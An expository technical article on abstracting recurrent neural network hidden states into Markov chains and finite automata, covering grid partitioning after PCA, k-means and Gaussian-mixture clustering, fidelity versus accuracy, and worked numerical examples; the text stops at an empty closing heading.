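# Turning the Hidden States of Recurrent Networks into Discrete-Time Markov Chains

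## Recurrent networks, traces and Markov chains

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as speech, text or strings of symbols, one element at a time. After each element it updates its hidden state, a vector of real numbers that carries information from earlier elements. A discrete-time Markov chain is a simpler and older kind of model, with a finite set of states and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built finite models of recurrent networks by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and recording how the hidden state moves between them. They want a model that is small enough to inspect, test or verify, but close enough to the network that the results apply to the network too.

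### The network and its traces

At step t the network holds a hidden state h(t) and receives an input x(t). Two functions give the next hidden state and the output y(t):

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = g(h(t+1))

The first hidden state, h(0), is usually the zero vector. After training, f and g are fixed and deterministic, so the same inputs from the same initial state always produce the same hidden states. In the simplest networks, f multiplies the input and the previous hidden state each by its own trained matrix, adds the results, and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each component. A classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, uses only the output after the last element.

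In such simple networks, the training signal from early elements tends to shrink toward zero over long sequences. Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks counter this with gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. An LSTM carries a second vector, the memory cell, alongside h.

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, chose simple networks for their extraction method because each hidden state then depends on the previous one but not on any earlier ones. They say that LSTMs and GRUs both lack this property. This is true of an LSTM if only the hidden state h is recorded, but recording the memory cell as well restores the property. A single-layer GRU already has the property because it has no separate memory cell.

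A trace is the sequence of hidden states h(0), h(1), …, h(n) that the network produces as it processes one input sequence. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, using a GRU trained on film reviews. After they remove common words, one review has nine words left, so its trace has nine vectors of 512 numbers each after the initial zero vector. They then group all the hidden states from the training data into two clusters, 0 and 1, and replace the nine vectors with their cluster labels, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The hidden state moves from cluster 1 to cluster 0 at the word "fine". The clusters partition the hidden-state space into two cells, and in the most direct construction each cell becomes one abstract state of the finite model.

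### Why a finite model

Engineers already have methods for testing feed-forward networks, and one can turn a recurrent network into a feed-forward one by unrolling it, which means writing out one copy of f for every input element. But each unrolled network handles only one input length. *Deep Cruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) points out that inputs of different lengths give unrolled networks with different numbers of layers, so there is no fixed set of layers for measuring how much of the network a test set has exercised. A given layer may also play different roles for different inputs.

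Listing the hidden states directly is also infeasible. The speech recogniser in *Deep Cruiser* has a state vector of 2,048 numbers at 64 bits each, which allows 2 to the power 131,072 bit patterns. Running a fifth of its training data through the network produced about 90 billion numbers. Du and colleagues kept three dimensions and divided each into ten intervals, which reduced the same recordings to 553 abstract states. A program can search 553 states exhaustively, check their properties, or detect when a running network enters a state that the training data never reached.

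### A Markov chain and one calculation by hand

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) consists of a finite set of states S, an initial distribution giving the probability of starting in each state, and a transition matrix P. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, so each row of P sums to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. A sequence of cells does not always have this property. The condition under which it does is called lumpability.

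A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a chain and computes the probability of a stated event. A basic case is reachability: the probability that the process enters a set G of goal states within n steps. Write r(s, n) for this probability when the process starts in s. If s belongs to G, then r(s, n) = 1. Otherwise r(s, 0) = 0, and

r(s, n+1) = Σ P(s, s′) · r(s′, n), with the sum running over all states s′.

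Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, illustrate this with a professor who has to answer a scheduling poll. From the state Away, the professor notices the email and moves to Doodling with probability p, or else stays Away. From Doodling, the professor finishes and moves to Done with probability q; otherwise an interruption leads back to Away. Done is permanent. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the probabilities of reaching Done are:

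| Steps allowed | From Away | From Doodling | From Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1 |

Each row follows from the one above it. For three steps from Away, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding the probabilities of the possible routes gives the same answer. The professor either goes to Doodling at once and finishes (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), or waits one step first (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2).

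PRISM and Storm, the main model checkers, carry out this kind of calculation on much larger chains, storing the transitions as sparse matrices or decision diagrams. Size remains the obstacle, since N professors have 3^N joint states. Li and colleagues' tool, Tessa, runs the recursion as array operations on graphics processors. It is much faster than PRISM and Storm on chains whose matrices have few zeros, but the number of states still grows exponentially with N.

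In the film-review example, the goal states are the two labels. After following the nine-word trace through their extracted model, Dong and colleagues use a model checker to compute the probability of eventually reaching each label from the state where the trace ends. The probabilities are 0.8463 for positive and 0.1537 for negative, so the model classifies the review as positive.

### Models that keep the input

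A DTMC records how often the network moved from one cell to another, but not which input, such as a word or sound, accompanied the move. Researchers often extract three other finite models from the same hidden states, all with symbols on their transitions.

| Model | Transitions from state s | How often each symbol occurs |
|---|---|---|
| DTMC | P(s, s′), summing to 1 over successors s′ | Mixed into P |
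| Deterministic finite automaton (DFA) | One successor for each symbol a | Absent |
| Probabilistic automaton | δ(s, a, s′), summing to 1 over symbols and successors together | Part of the model |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | P(s′ given s and a), summing to 1 over s′ for each input a | Left open |

A DFA also has accepting states, and it accepts a string if the last symbol leads to one of them. A probabilistic automaton instead assigns a probability to each string. In the standard version that Marzouk (2020) sets out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, each state also has a stopping probability, and this and the probabilities of its outgoing transitions sum to 1. The automaton's symbols can differ from the network's inputs. In Dong and colleagues' automaton, they are the names of clusters and labels, not words.

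The difference between a DTMC and an MDP is easy to miss, because the same recordings yield either. Du and colleagues drew three traces crossing four cells and used the drawing twice. In *Deep Cruiser* they built an MDP from it, and at one cell a fixed input leaves two possible successors with probability 1/2 each. The following year Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, built a DTMC, in which that cell has four successors at 1/4 each. In general,

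P(s, s′) = Σ Pr(a given s) · P(s′ given s and a), with the sum running over the inputs a.

Suppose two inputs are equally common at a cell, and each leads to a different pair of successors with probability 1/2 apiece. In the DTMC, each of the four successors then has probability 1/4. A DTMC's probabilities therefore depend on the choice of recorded input sequences as well as on the network. The probabilities of 1/2 remain in the MDP because, although the network is deterministic, a cell holds many hidden states, and similar inputs can send them to different cells.

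A DTMC suits questions about typical behaviour on inputs like the recorded ones. An analyst needs an MDP to find the worst behaviour that any sequence of inputs could cause, because an MDP leaves the inputs free to vary.

### Accuracy and fidelity

An extracted model can do well at the network's task without being a good copy of the network, and the reverse. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share on which the model and the network give the same label, right or wrong. For a model A, a network R and a test set T,

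fidelity = (number of x in T with A(x) = R(x)) / (number of x in T).

Dong and colleagues report both accuracy and agreement with the network for the Tomita grammars, seven small artificial languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that serve as a standard test. The fifth contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Their LSTM never learned it well and was right on 74.5% of test strings. The model they extracted was right on 74.9% and agreed with the network on 99.3%, so it copied the network very closely even though it recognised the language poorly. On the sixth grammar, the network was right on 64.0% of strings and the model on 61.7%, but they disagreed on 13.5%.

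With two labels, the accuracies of the model and the network can differ by at most 1 minus the fidelity. High fidelity therefore implies similar accuracies, but the converse is false. If each is right on 75% of inputs and they err on different ones, they agree on only half of the inputs.

An extracted model can also be more accurate than its network. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues tested trained networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The networks usually got fewer than 1% wrong, while the correct extracted DFA got none wrong, so its fidelity to a network equalled that network's accuracy. This is a success for someone who wants a recogniser to use in place of the network, as Ginn and colleagues do, and they judge their extracted machines by accuracy. It is a drawback for someone looking for the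 network's faults, because the extracted DFA does not reproduce them.

Fidelity figures also depend on the model's input. Dong and colleagues feed their automaton the network's own trace, so the network has already processed the words and the automaton only has to turn a path through the clusters into a label. A DFA that reads only the input symbols has a harder task. A DTMC alone produces no output for a given input, so fidelity applies to it only after someone labels its states.

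### From automata to probabilities

Giles and colleagues called their 1991 procedure dynamic state partitioning. They divided the range of each hidden neuron, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, giving q^N cells for N neurons. Starting from the cell containing the initial hidden state, they fed in each symbol, noted the next cell, and added it to the automaton if it was new. A standard algorithm then merged redundant states. They tested this on a randomly generated grammar they had not looked at and recovered its ten-state automaton. A network with six neurons yielded it at q = 2, 3 and 4. Other values of q gave automata that were all different and usually very large, so they chose the smallest one that kept recurring across runs. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles studied the quality of the rules that such a procedure yields.

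Kolen (1993) soon questioned these methods in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that a network's sensitivity to its starting point, combined with coarse measurement of its states, can lead them to illusory finite-state descriptions. As Ginn and colleagues recount, Casey proved in 1996 that a network which robustly models a regular language (one that some DFA recognises) must organise its hidden states to match the automaton. This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem does not cover networks that learned their language imperfectly or tasks, such as judging film reviews, for which no exact automaton exists.

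Researchers also began extracting probabilistic models in the 1990s. Tiňo and Köteleš (1999), in *Extracting finite-state representations from recurrent neural networks trained on chaotic symbolic sequences*, extracted finite-state machines with random transitions. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered hidden states and counted which symbol came next in each cluster. They found that networks with small random weights have meaningful clusters before any training, and recommended models extracted from untrained networks as a baseline.

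From 2018 the work spread to larger networks and to software testing. Du and colleagues' models date from that year, as does *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, which describes how to infer an automaton with numerical weights from a network's answers to queries, without access to its hidden states. Dong and colleagues' results show the advantage of using probabilities. On IMDB film reviews, their probabilistic automaton, which kept all the transitions between clusters, agreed with the network 96% of the time, while a DFA that kept only the most frequent transitions agreed 62% of the time. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) extends the approach to transformers, testing finite-state abstractions of trained models against random processes whose true dynamics are known.

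## Reducing dimensions and cutting the space into a grid

The simplest way to partition a hidden-state space is to lay a grid over it. Giles and colleagues divided the range of every neuron into equal intervals, and Omlin and Giles did the same with networks of eight neurons. Three intervals per neuron give such a network 3^8 = 6,561 boxes, and the extraction visits only some of them. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, even two intervals per number give 2^2048 boxes. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav concluded that the method does not scale to networks of practical size. In *DeepCruiser* (2018) and *DeepStellar* (2019), Du and colleagues avoided the problem by reducing the number of dimensions before applying the grid.

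### From hidden states to boxes

The analyst first runs training inputs through the trained network and stores every hidden state. In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues sampled these inputs at random from the speech recogniser's training data. For *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues ran 193,284 audio clips through two speech recognisers and 60,000 images of handwritten digits through two smaller networks. They chose training data because it best reflects what the network has learned.

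The second step is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original coordinates with new ones ordered by how much the data vary along them. PCA subtracts the mean hidden state h̄ from every recording and finds the direction u₁ along which the results have the largest variance. It then finds the direction u₂ with the largest variance among those at right angles to u₁, and so on. Each direction is a vector of length 1, and the new coordinates of a hidden state h are

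z_d = u_d · (h − h̄), for d = 1, 2, …, k.

The analyst keeps the first k coordinates and drops the rest. Du and colleagues kept three in *DeepCruiser* and two, three or six in *DeepStellar*, from hidden states of 128 to 4,096 numbers. Neither paper reports what share of the variance these coordinates explained.

The third step cuts each component into m intervals of equal length. Let lb_d and ub_d be the smallest and largest values of component d in the recordings. Interval i on that component, with i running from 0 to m − 1, is

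[ lb_d + i · (ub_d − lb_d)/m , lb_d + (i + 1) · (ub_d − lb_d)/m ].

As the intervals are defined, a point exactly on a cut belongs to two of them. A program can assign it to the upper one, so that the index is m · (z_d − lb_d)/(ub_d − lb_d), rounded down. The exception is ub_d, which stays in the last interval.

One interval from each component defines a box, so there are m^k boxes. Each box that contains at least one recorded hidden state becomes an abstract state. In *DeepCruiser*, 553 of the 10^3 = 1,000 boxes are occupied, which gives 553 abstract states. The analyst then uses the same mean, directions and bounds to turn any new trace into a sequence of boxes. Counting the moves between boxes gives the transition probabilities.

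With k = 2, m = 5 and bounds of −1 and 1 on both components, each interval is 0.4 long, and the cuts lie at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For the point (0.35, −0.7), the first index is 5 × 1.35/2 = 3.375, rounded down to 3, and the second is 5 × 0.3/2 = 0.75, rounded down to 0, so the point falls in box (3, 0). For the point (0.65, −0.7), the first index is 4.125, rounded down to 4, and the second is still 0, so the point falls in box (4, 0).

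### Distance on the grid

Du and colleagues define the distance between two boxes as the sum of the differences between their indices:

Dist(s, s′) = Σ |I_d(s) − I_d(s′)|, with the sum running over the k components,

where I_d(s) is the index of box s on component d. Boxes (3, 0) and (4, 0) are at distance 1. Boxes that touch only at a corner, such as (3, 0) and (4, 1), are at distance 2.

The definition also works outside the bounds if the numbering continues there. For the point (1.3, −0.7), the first index comes to 5.75, which rounds down to 5, so the point falls in box (5, 0), one step beyond (4, 0). A hidden state that resembles nothing in the training data still gets a box, and the distance from that box to the nearest occupied one measures how unfamiliar the state is. A state that falls in an empty box inside the bounds also counts as unfamiliar.

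Du and colleagues use this to judge test sets. They take all unoccupied boxes within n steps of an occupied one, with n = 3 or 6, and compute the share that the test inputs reach. The shares were tiny in their experiments, even for inputs designed to fool the networks. Part of the reason may be that a single box has so many other boxes nearby, with 62 within three steps when k = 3 and 376 when k = 6. The network may be unable to reach many of them with any input, so a low share is weak evidence that a test set is poor.

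Grid distance also only roughly approximates distance in the hidden-state space. In the example, 0.21 and 0.59 on the first component fall in the same interval, while 0.59 and 0.61 are one step apart. Step size differs between components because each has its own bounds. A step along the first component is usually longer than one along the third, because the first usually has the widest range.

### What PCA keeps and loses

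PCA keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, regardless of how much each direction affects the output. It can therefore discard a direction in which they vary little, even if that direction strongly affects the output.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the recordings contain four hidden states equally often: (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). To compute its output, the network multiplies h₂ by 50 and applies a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is 0.993 when h₂ is 0.1 and 0.007 when h₂ is −0.1, whatever the value of h₁. But h₁ has a variance of 1 and h₂ only 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is h₁, with 99% of the total variance.

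Keeping only that component loses all information about the output. The states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) become the same point, so no number of intervals can separate them. Every occupied box contains both outputs equally often, and a guess based on the box is right half the time. Keeping both components separates the outputs with only two intervals per component, because the grid cuts the short range of h₂ into as many pieces as the long range of h₁.

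Dropping components also makes unfamiliar hidden states harder to detect. If only h₁ is kept, the state (1, 5) falls in the same box as (1, 0.1), even though the training data contain no state like (1, 5).

Trained recurrent networks can behave like this example. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained two networks to produce an output that rotates clockwise or anticlockwise on command. One started training with small output weights and the other with large ones. They then reconstructed each network's output from the leading principal components of its hidden states and measured R², the share of the output's variation that the reconstruction recovers. Two components gave an R² of 0.99 for the first network and 0.005 for the second, which needed eight to pass 0.9. Variance in the hidden states did not reveal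 this difference, since four components captured 90% of it in the first network and five did in the second. Dividing each of eight components into ten intervals would produce a grid of 100 million boxes.

A similar imbalance appears in feed-forward networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The leading components separated the inputs clearly by the simple feature but hardly at all by the complex one. The imbalance arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first.

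PCA has also done poorly in recent comparisons on other kinds of network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA ranked below most alternatives at detecting concepts in a model's activations and at steering the model, and that it generally does worse than simple methods that use labels.

Three components may still have been enough for Du and colleagues' networks. Their best detectors of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, used three components and scored 89% on speech and up to 97% on images. But a high share of variance does not by itself justify a choice of k. A more direct check is to rebuild each hidden state from its k coordinates, as h̄ + Σ z_d u_d, and pass the result through the network's output function g. If the outputs change much, k is too small, and a finer grid will not help.

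### The case against equal intervals

Equal-width intervals suit evenly spread data, but hidden states are usually spread unevenly. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded values on one component, 960 lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and ten lie in each of the other four intervals of the earlier example. The model then captures almost none of the changes within the middle interval. The usual alternative is to place the cuts so that each interval holds the same number of recordings, here 200. This gives more detail where the data are dense, but it also puts cuts through the densest regions. The outer intervals become very wide, so a step on the grid no longer has a fixed length along a component.

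Extreme values are a more serious problem, because the bounds are the smallest and largest recorded values. Adding a single hidden state at 9 to data between −1 and 1 widens the intervals from 0.4 to 2, and practically everything else falls into the first one. Omlin and Giles did not face this problem because their neurons could only take values between 0 and 1. After PCA, the bounds depend on the sample, so more recordings can move every cut. Setting the bounds at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles and continuing the interval numbering beyond them can reduce this risk.

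The positions of the cuts also don't depend on any groups in the data. In the example, a tight group of hidden states around 0.6 lies on both sides of a cut, so a trace that stays within the group can appear to jump between two abstract states. With k components, a group on a corner of the grid can be split across as many as 2^k boxes (8 for k = 3 and 64 for k = 6). Shifting the grid slightly would remove these splits but might create others.

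Moving the cuts can also change the extracted automaton, as Giles and colleagues had seen. Omlin and Giles found that different cuts can produce different automata even when all of them classify every training string correctly, and recommended using the smallest number of intervals that fits the training data. For networks trained on 1,000 strings, the automata chosen this way misclassified 0.02% of random strings of length 1,000, compared with 4.41% for the other automata that fitted the training data. With only 50 training strings, the advantage disappeared. The rule requires a known correct classification for each string and an automaton that can reproduce it, so it does not apply directly to a Markov chain.

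Weiss and colleagues object to any partition that the analyst fixes before extraction begins, because the procedure cannot detect when the partition is too coarse. Marzouk points out that one box in an overly coarse grid can hold hidden states produced by input histories that the network should treat differently later. The objection applies equally to clusters chosen in advance.

### Why Du and colleagues preferred a grid

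Du and colleagues used a grid mainly because they judged that k-means, which groups hidden states around a chosen number of centres, would not scale to the state spaces of speech and language networks. For *DeepCruiser*, they recorded roughly 44 million hidden states, which contain 90 billion numbers and fill about 720 gigabytes. They fitted even the PCA for the speech recognisers in *DeepStellar* on a random 20% of the hidden states.

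Neither paper compares the running times of the two methods, but judging by the number of multiplications, most of the saving seems to come from PCA. Finding the nearest of 553 centres for a hidden state of 2,048 numbers takes about 1.1 million multiplications. Reducing the hidden state to three components takes 6,144. After that, finding its box takes about three more, and finding the nearest of 553 centres takes 1,659. Du, Xie and colleagues also credit PCA with reducing the computation needed for the abstraction in their short software paper, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*. The grid still takes less computation to set up, since it needs only the smallest and largest value on each component, while k-means passes through the data repeatedly until its centres settle.

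Their second reason, that precision is easy to adjust, is stronger. Changing m requires no refitting, and doubling it divides each box exactly into smaller ones, whereas clusters refitted with more centres may not fit inside the old clusters. A grid also has boxes for unfamiliar hidden states, while k-means assigns every point to its nearest centre, however far away, unless the analyst adds a cut-off.

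Later work on language models applies PCA first and then uses either a grid or clusters. *LUNA* (2023) offers both, and for the grid it first combines hidden states from several successive steps, so that each abstract state reflects some recent history. In *PoLLMgraph*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a grid with a Gaussian mixture, a clustering method that describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, for detecting false answers from four language models. They used labelled examples to estimate how traces move between abstract states in true and in false answers, and then checked which pattern a new trace fitted better. They also tried a hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of unobserved states behind the grid boxes or clusters. The scores below give the chance that the detector ranks a false answer as more suspect than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

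| Model of the traces | Test set | Grid | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | TruthfulQA | 0.64–0.69 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Markov chain | HaluEval | 0.62–0.69 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Hidden Markov model | TruthfulQA | 0.84–0.87 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Hidden Markov model | HaluEval | 0.71–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 |

The grid did clearly worse than clustering in only one of the four comparisons, which used a plain Markov chain on TruthfulQA. With a hidden Markov model, the grid and clustering scored about the same, perhaps because the model's unobserved states can group boxes that the grid has separated. The choice between a plain chain and a hidden Markov model affected the scores more than the choice between boxes and clusters. However, the comparisons used transformers rather than recurrent networks, and they measured only how well the traces separate true answers from false ones.

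## Grouping hidden states by clustering

Clustering derives the cells from the recorded hidden states, whereas a grid ignores any groups in them. Hidden states that lie close together therefore usually share a cell. This should work well if a trained network keeps its hidden states in separate groups that correspond to the states of an automaton. According to *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), methods that extract automata, hidden Markov models and other finite models from recorded hidden states are based on the hypothesis that networks do this. K-means is the most popular clustering method for this purpose, and researchers had applied it to recurrent networks by 1993.

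### k-means on six points

Given recorded points and a chosen number k, k-means looks for k clusters C₁, …, C_k with centres μ₁, …, μ_k that minimise the total squared distance from the points to their centres:

J = Σ_j Σ |z − μ_j|², with the inner sum running over the points z in C_j.

Finding the best possible clusters is too slow for large data sets. The usual algorithm instead starts with k centres and repeats two steps. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves every centre to the mean of its points. Neither step can increase J, and the algorithm stops when the assignments no longer change.

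Suppose we split six points in the plane into k = 2 clusters: A (0, 0), B (1, 2), C (2, 1), D (8, 10), E (9, 8) and F (10, 9). We start with A and B as the centres, which is a poor choice because they belong to the same group. The squared distance from C is 2² + 1² = 5 to A and 1² + 1² = 2 to B, so C joins B's cluster. D, E and F are also closer to B than to A, so they join the same cluster.

| Step | Centres | Clusters | J |
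|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment | (0, 0) and (1, 2) | A; B, C, D, E, F | 345 |
| First update | (0, 0) and (6, 6) | A; B, C, D, E, F | 140 |
| Second assignment | (0, 0) and (6, 6) | A, B, C; D, E, F | 68 |
| Second update | (1, 1) and (9, 9) | A, B, C; D, E, F | 8 |

A third assignment changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

Here k-means reaches a good clustering despite the bad start, but with k = 3 the result depends on the starting centres. Starting from A, B and D, it ends with the clusters {A}, {B, C} and {D, E, F}. Starting from A, D and E, it ends with {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. Both have J = 5, so J does not distinguish them. In larger problems a bad start can also leave J well above its minimum. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J, or use k-means++, which spreads out the starting centres. It picks each new centre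 at random from the points, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If A is the first centre, the next is D, E or F with probability 490/500, or 98%.

The final centres also divide the whole space, including regions with no recordings, into cells. A new hidden state belongs to the cell of its nearest centre, so the border between two cells is straight and lies halfway between their centres. In the example, the border is the line x + y = 10.

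### Gaussian mixtures

A border halfway between centres is a poor choice when one group is tight and the other is spread out. Suppose two equally large groups lie along a line, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the other with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. With centres at 0 and 10, k-means assigns a point at 4 to the tight group, although the point is eight standard deviations from that group's mean and only two from the other's.

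A Gaussian mixture gives each cluster its own size and shape. It models the density of the data as

p(z) = Σ π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j), with the sum running over the k clusters,

where π_j is the share of the data in cluster j, and N is a bell-shaped density with mean μ_j and covariance matrix Σ_j, which sets the cluster's width in every direction. The fitting procedure resembles k-means, except that each point belongs partly to every cluster. Its degree of membership in cluster j is π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j) / p(z). The procedure computes these degrees, re-estimates the shares, means and covariances with the degrees as weights, and repeats. To get a partition, the analyst assigns each point to the cluster in which its degree is highest. In the example above, the point at 4 goes to the wide group.

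The extra flexibility adds many parameters. A covariance matrix for 256 dimensions contains 32,896 separate numbers, and one for 20 dimensions contains 210. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore used PCA to reduce the hidden states of GRU networks to 20 dimensions before fitting a mixture of 40 Gaussians. The tool shows programmers a text-processing network as a diagram of abstract states. It abandoned the grid of *DeepStellar* because new hidden states can fall outside the grid's intervals and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

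On test data, the 40-state models agreed with the networks on 99.88% of comments in a toxicity task, 97.04% of questions in a task about insincere questions, and 85.59% of news articles in a four-topic task. High agreement was easier to reach in the toxicity task because about 92% of the training comments had the same label. Agreement was lower with fewer states and changed little beyond 40.

### The majority vote

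To build an automaton, a program counts the number of times, N_a(i, j), that symbol a takes the network from cluster i to cluster j. A DFA allows only one successor for each state and symbol, so the usual rule keeps the j with the largest count and discards the others. Extra clusters do little harm to a DFA because redundant states can be merged afterwards, and Marzouk describes the general practice as choosing a generous k and then merging.

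Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* that conflicting transitions often arise because k, the number of clusters, is too small. One cluster may then hold two groups of hidden states that the same symbol sends to different clusters.

If 60 of 100 recorded moves go to cluster 3 and 40 to cluster 4, the majority vote sends all 100 to cluster 3. The DFA is then in the wrong state after 40 of them, and later symbols may not correct the error. A probabilistic model keeps both successors, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It cannot predict which move a particular input will cause, but it reproduces how often each move occurs and shows that the cluster mixes different kinds of hidden state. Summing N_a(i, j) over all symbols a gives the transition counts for a DTMC.

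When 99 of 100 moves agree, the vote may remove only a stray hidden state near a border. But the low fidelity of Dong and colleagues' DFA showed that the vote removed much more for film reviews. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, also blame the vote for their automata being less accurate than the networks. In one LSTM's automaton, the vote left four of the 13 clusters cut off from the rest.

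### Experiments with extracted automata

Wang and colleagues tested k-means on second-order networks, which have a separate weight for every combination of an input neuron, a current hidden neuron and a next hidden neuron. For each of the seven Tomita grammars, they trained ten networks from random initial hidden states, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They extracted a DFA from each network with every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly.

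The success rate averaged 75% and ranged from 50% on the third grammar to 100% on the first. Some failures on the third grammar were unavoidable because it needs five states, and 20 of its 130 extractions used only three or four clusters. With larger k, accuracy was high and varied little between networks. This partly answers Kolen's worry that extraction depends on the network's starting point, at least for small networks that have learned their language fully.

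The extracted DFA could be correct while the network still made mistakes. After ten passes through the training data for the third grammar, one network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings of 200 symbols. The DFA extracted from it made no errors on the long strings. On the fifth grammar, however, extraction produced the correct DFA only once the network had stopped making mistakes.

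Other architectures gave less consistent results. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared simple, second-order, GRU and LSTM networks, along with a type that approximates second-order networks. Most did well on the easy grammars. On grammars 5 and 6, the hardest, second-order networks and their approximation were far more likely to yield the correct DFA. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) reports the same pattern and also finds differences between gated networks. On one grammar, DFAs from LSTMs averaged 89% accuracy and those from GRUs 99%.

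Hou and Zhou used k-means++ to cluster the hidden states of simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and minimal gated units (MGUs), which have a single gate. They trained five networks of each type per task, each with three layers of ten neurons. One task was to pick out the string 0110 from the 16 strings of four binary symbols, and another was to reject strings containing 000. For these two tasks they recorded the smallest number of clusters, k, at which the automaton reached a set accuracy, and the table gives the averages. For a third task, judging film reviews, they used two clusters.

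| Network | k for 100% on 0110 | k for 70% on 000 | Network's accuracy on reviews | Automaton's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGU | 6 | 13.6 | 81.8% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
| Simple | 11 | 72.2 | 64.7% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| GRU | 11.2 | 159.4 | 81.1% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| LSTM | 14.6 | 31.8 | 72.0% | 66.9% | 75.1% |

The GRU figure for 000 is too low because three of the five GRUs had not reached 70% even with 200 clusters, and Hou and Zhou counted each of those three as 201.

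The 000 task uses the same language as the fourth Tomita grammar, which a four-state DFA recognises. Wang and colleagues recovered a fully accurate DFA for it in at least half of their extractions, using at most 15 clusters. Hou and Zhou's results differ partly because their networks never learned the task perfectly. Hou and Zhou also appear to have clustered vectors of only ten numbers, although three layers carried the network's memory. If so, two identical vectors could have different successors, and no clustering could separate them.

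On film reviews, two clusters worked better than any larger number up to 20. A likely reason is that the automaton needs a transition for every pair of cluster and word, and 200 reviews contain few examples of most pairs. With more clusters, there are fewer examples per pair. Hou and Zhou built and tested the automata on the same 200 reviews, so the accuracies do not show how well the automata would perform on new reviews.

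A second version of k-means adds a word's position in its review to the hidden state, using a separate coordinate for each review. With majority voting among five automata, this raised the MGU result to 85.0%, above the network's own 81.8%. But the method is hard to use for monitoring, because the position in a long review can far outweigh hidden values between −1 and 1, and a new review has no coordinate of its own.

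A high proportion of accepted strings can also mislead, because an automaton that accepts everything would score 100%. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) clustered 5,000 hidden states of a small LSTM that had learned to predict the next symbol in an artificial grammar. With more than 100 clusters, the resulting automata accepted 85% to 100% of valid sequences. The clusters were also well separated, but a large k can produce this separation by giving each common beginning of a sequence its own cluster, since identical beginnings produce identical hidden states.

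An alternative to clustering is L*, an algorithm that Weiss and colleagues adapted to build a DFA from a network's answers to queries. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues trained 3,600 networks and extracted 18,000 DFAs by clustering and 3,600 with L*. On the Tomita grammars, the methods did about equally well when the networks were perfectly trained. When training was stopped early, L* produced DFAs with more than 100 states for the fifth and sixth grammars, while clustering stayed close to the correct number. This is partly because a DFA built from k clusters cannot have more than about k states. Dave and colleagues also kept only the best of the five DFAs they extracted from each network by clustering.

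Some methods do not require a fixed k. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes starting an automaton with one state per input sequence, then merging the states of sequences whose hidden states overlap. If every transition then leads to an existing state, the automaton is finite and complete. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata* mentions a related method that merges two states only if their hidden states lie within a distance d. The analyst still has to choose how close hidden states must be to count as the same state.

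### Clusters and boxes on the same data

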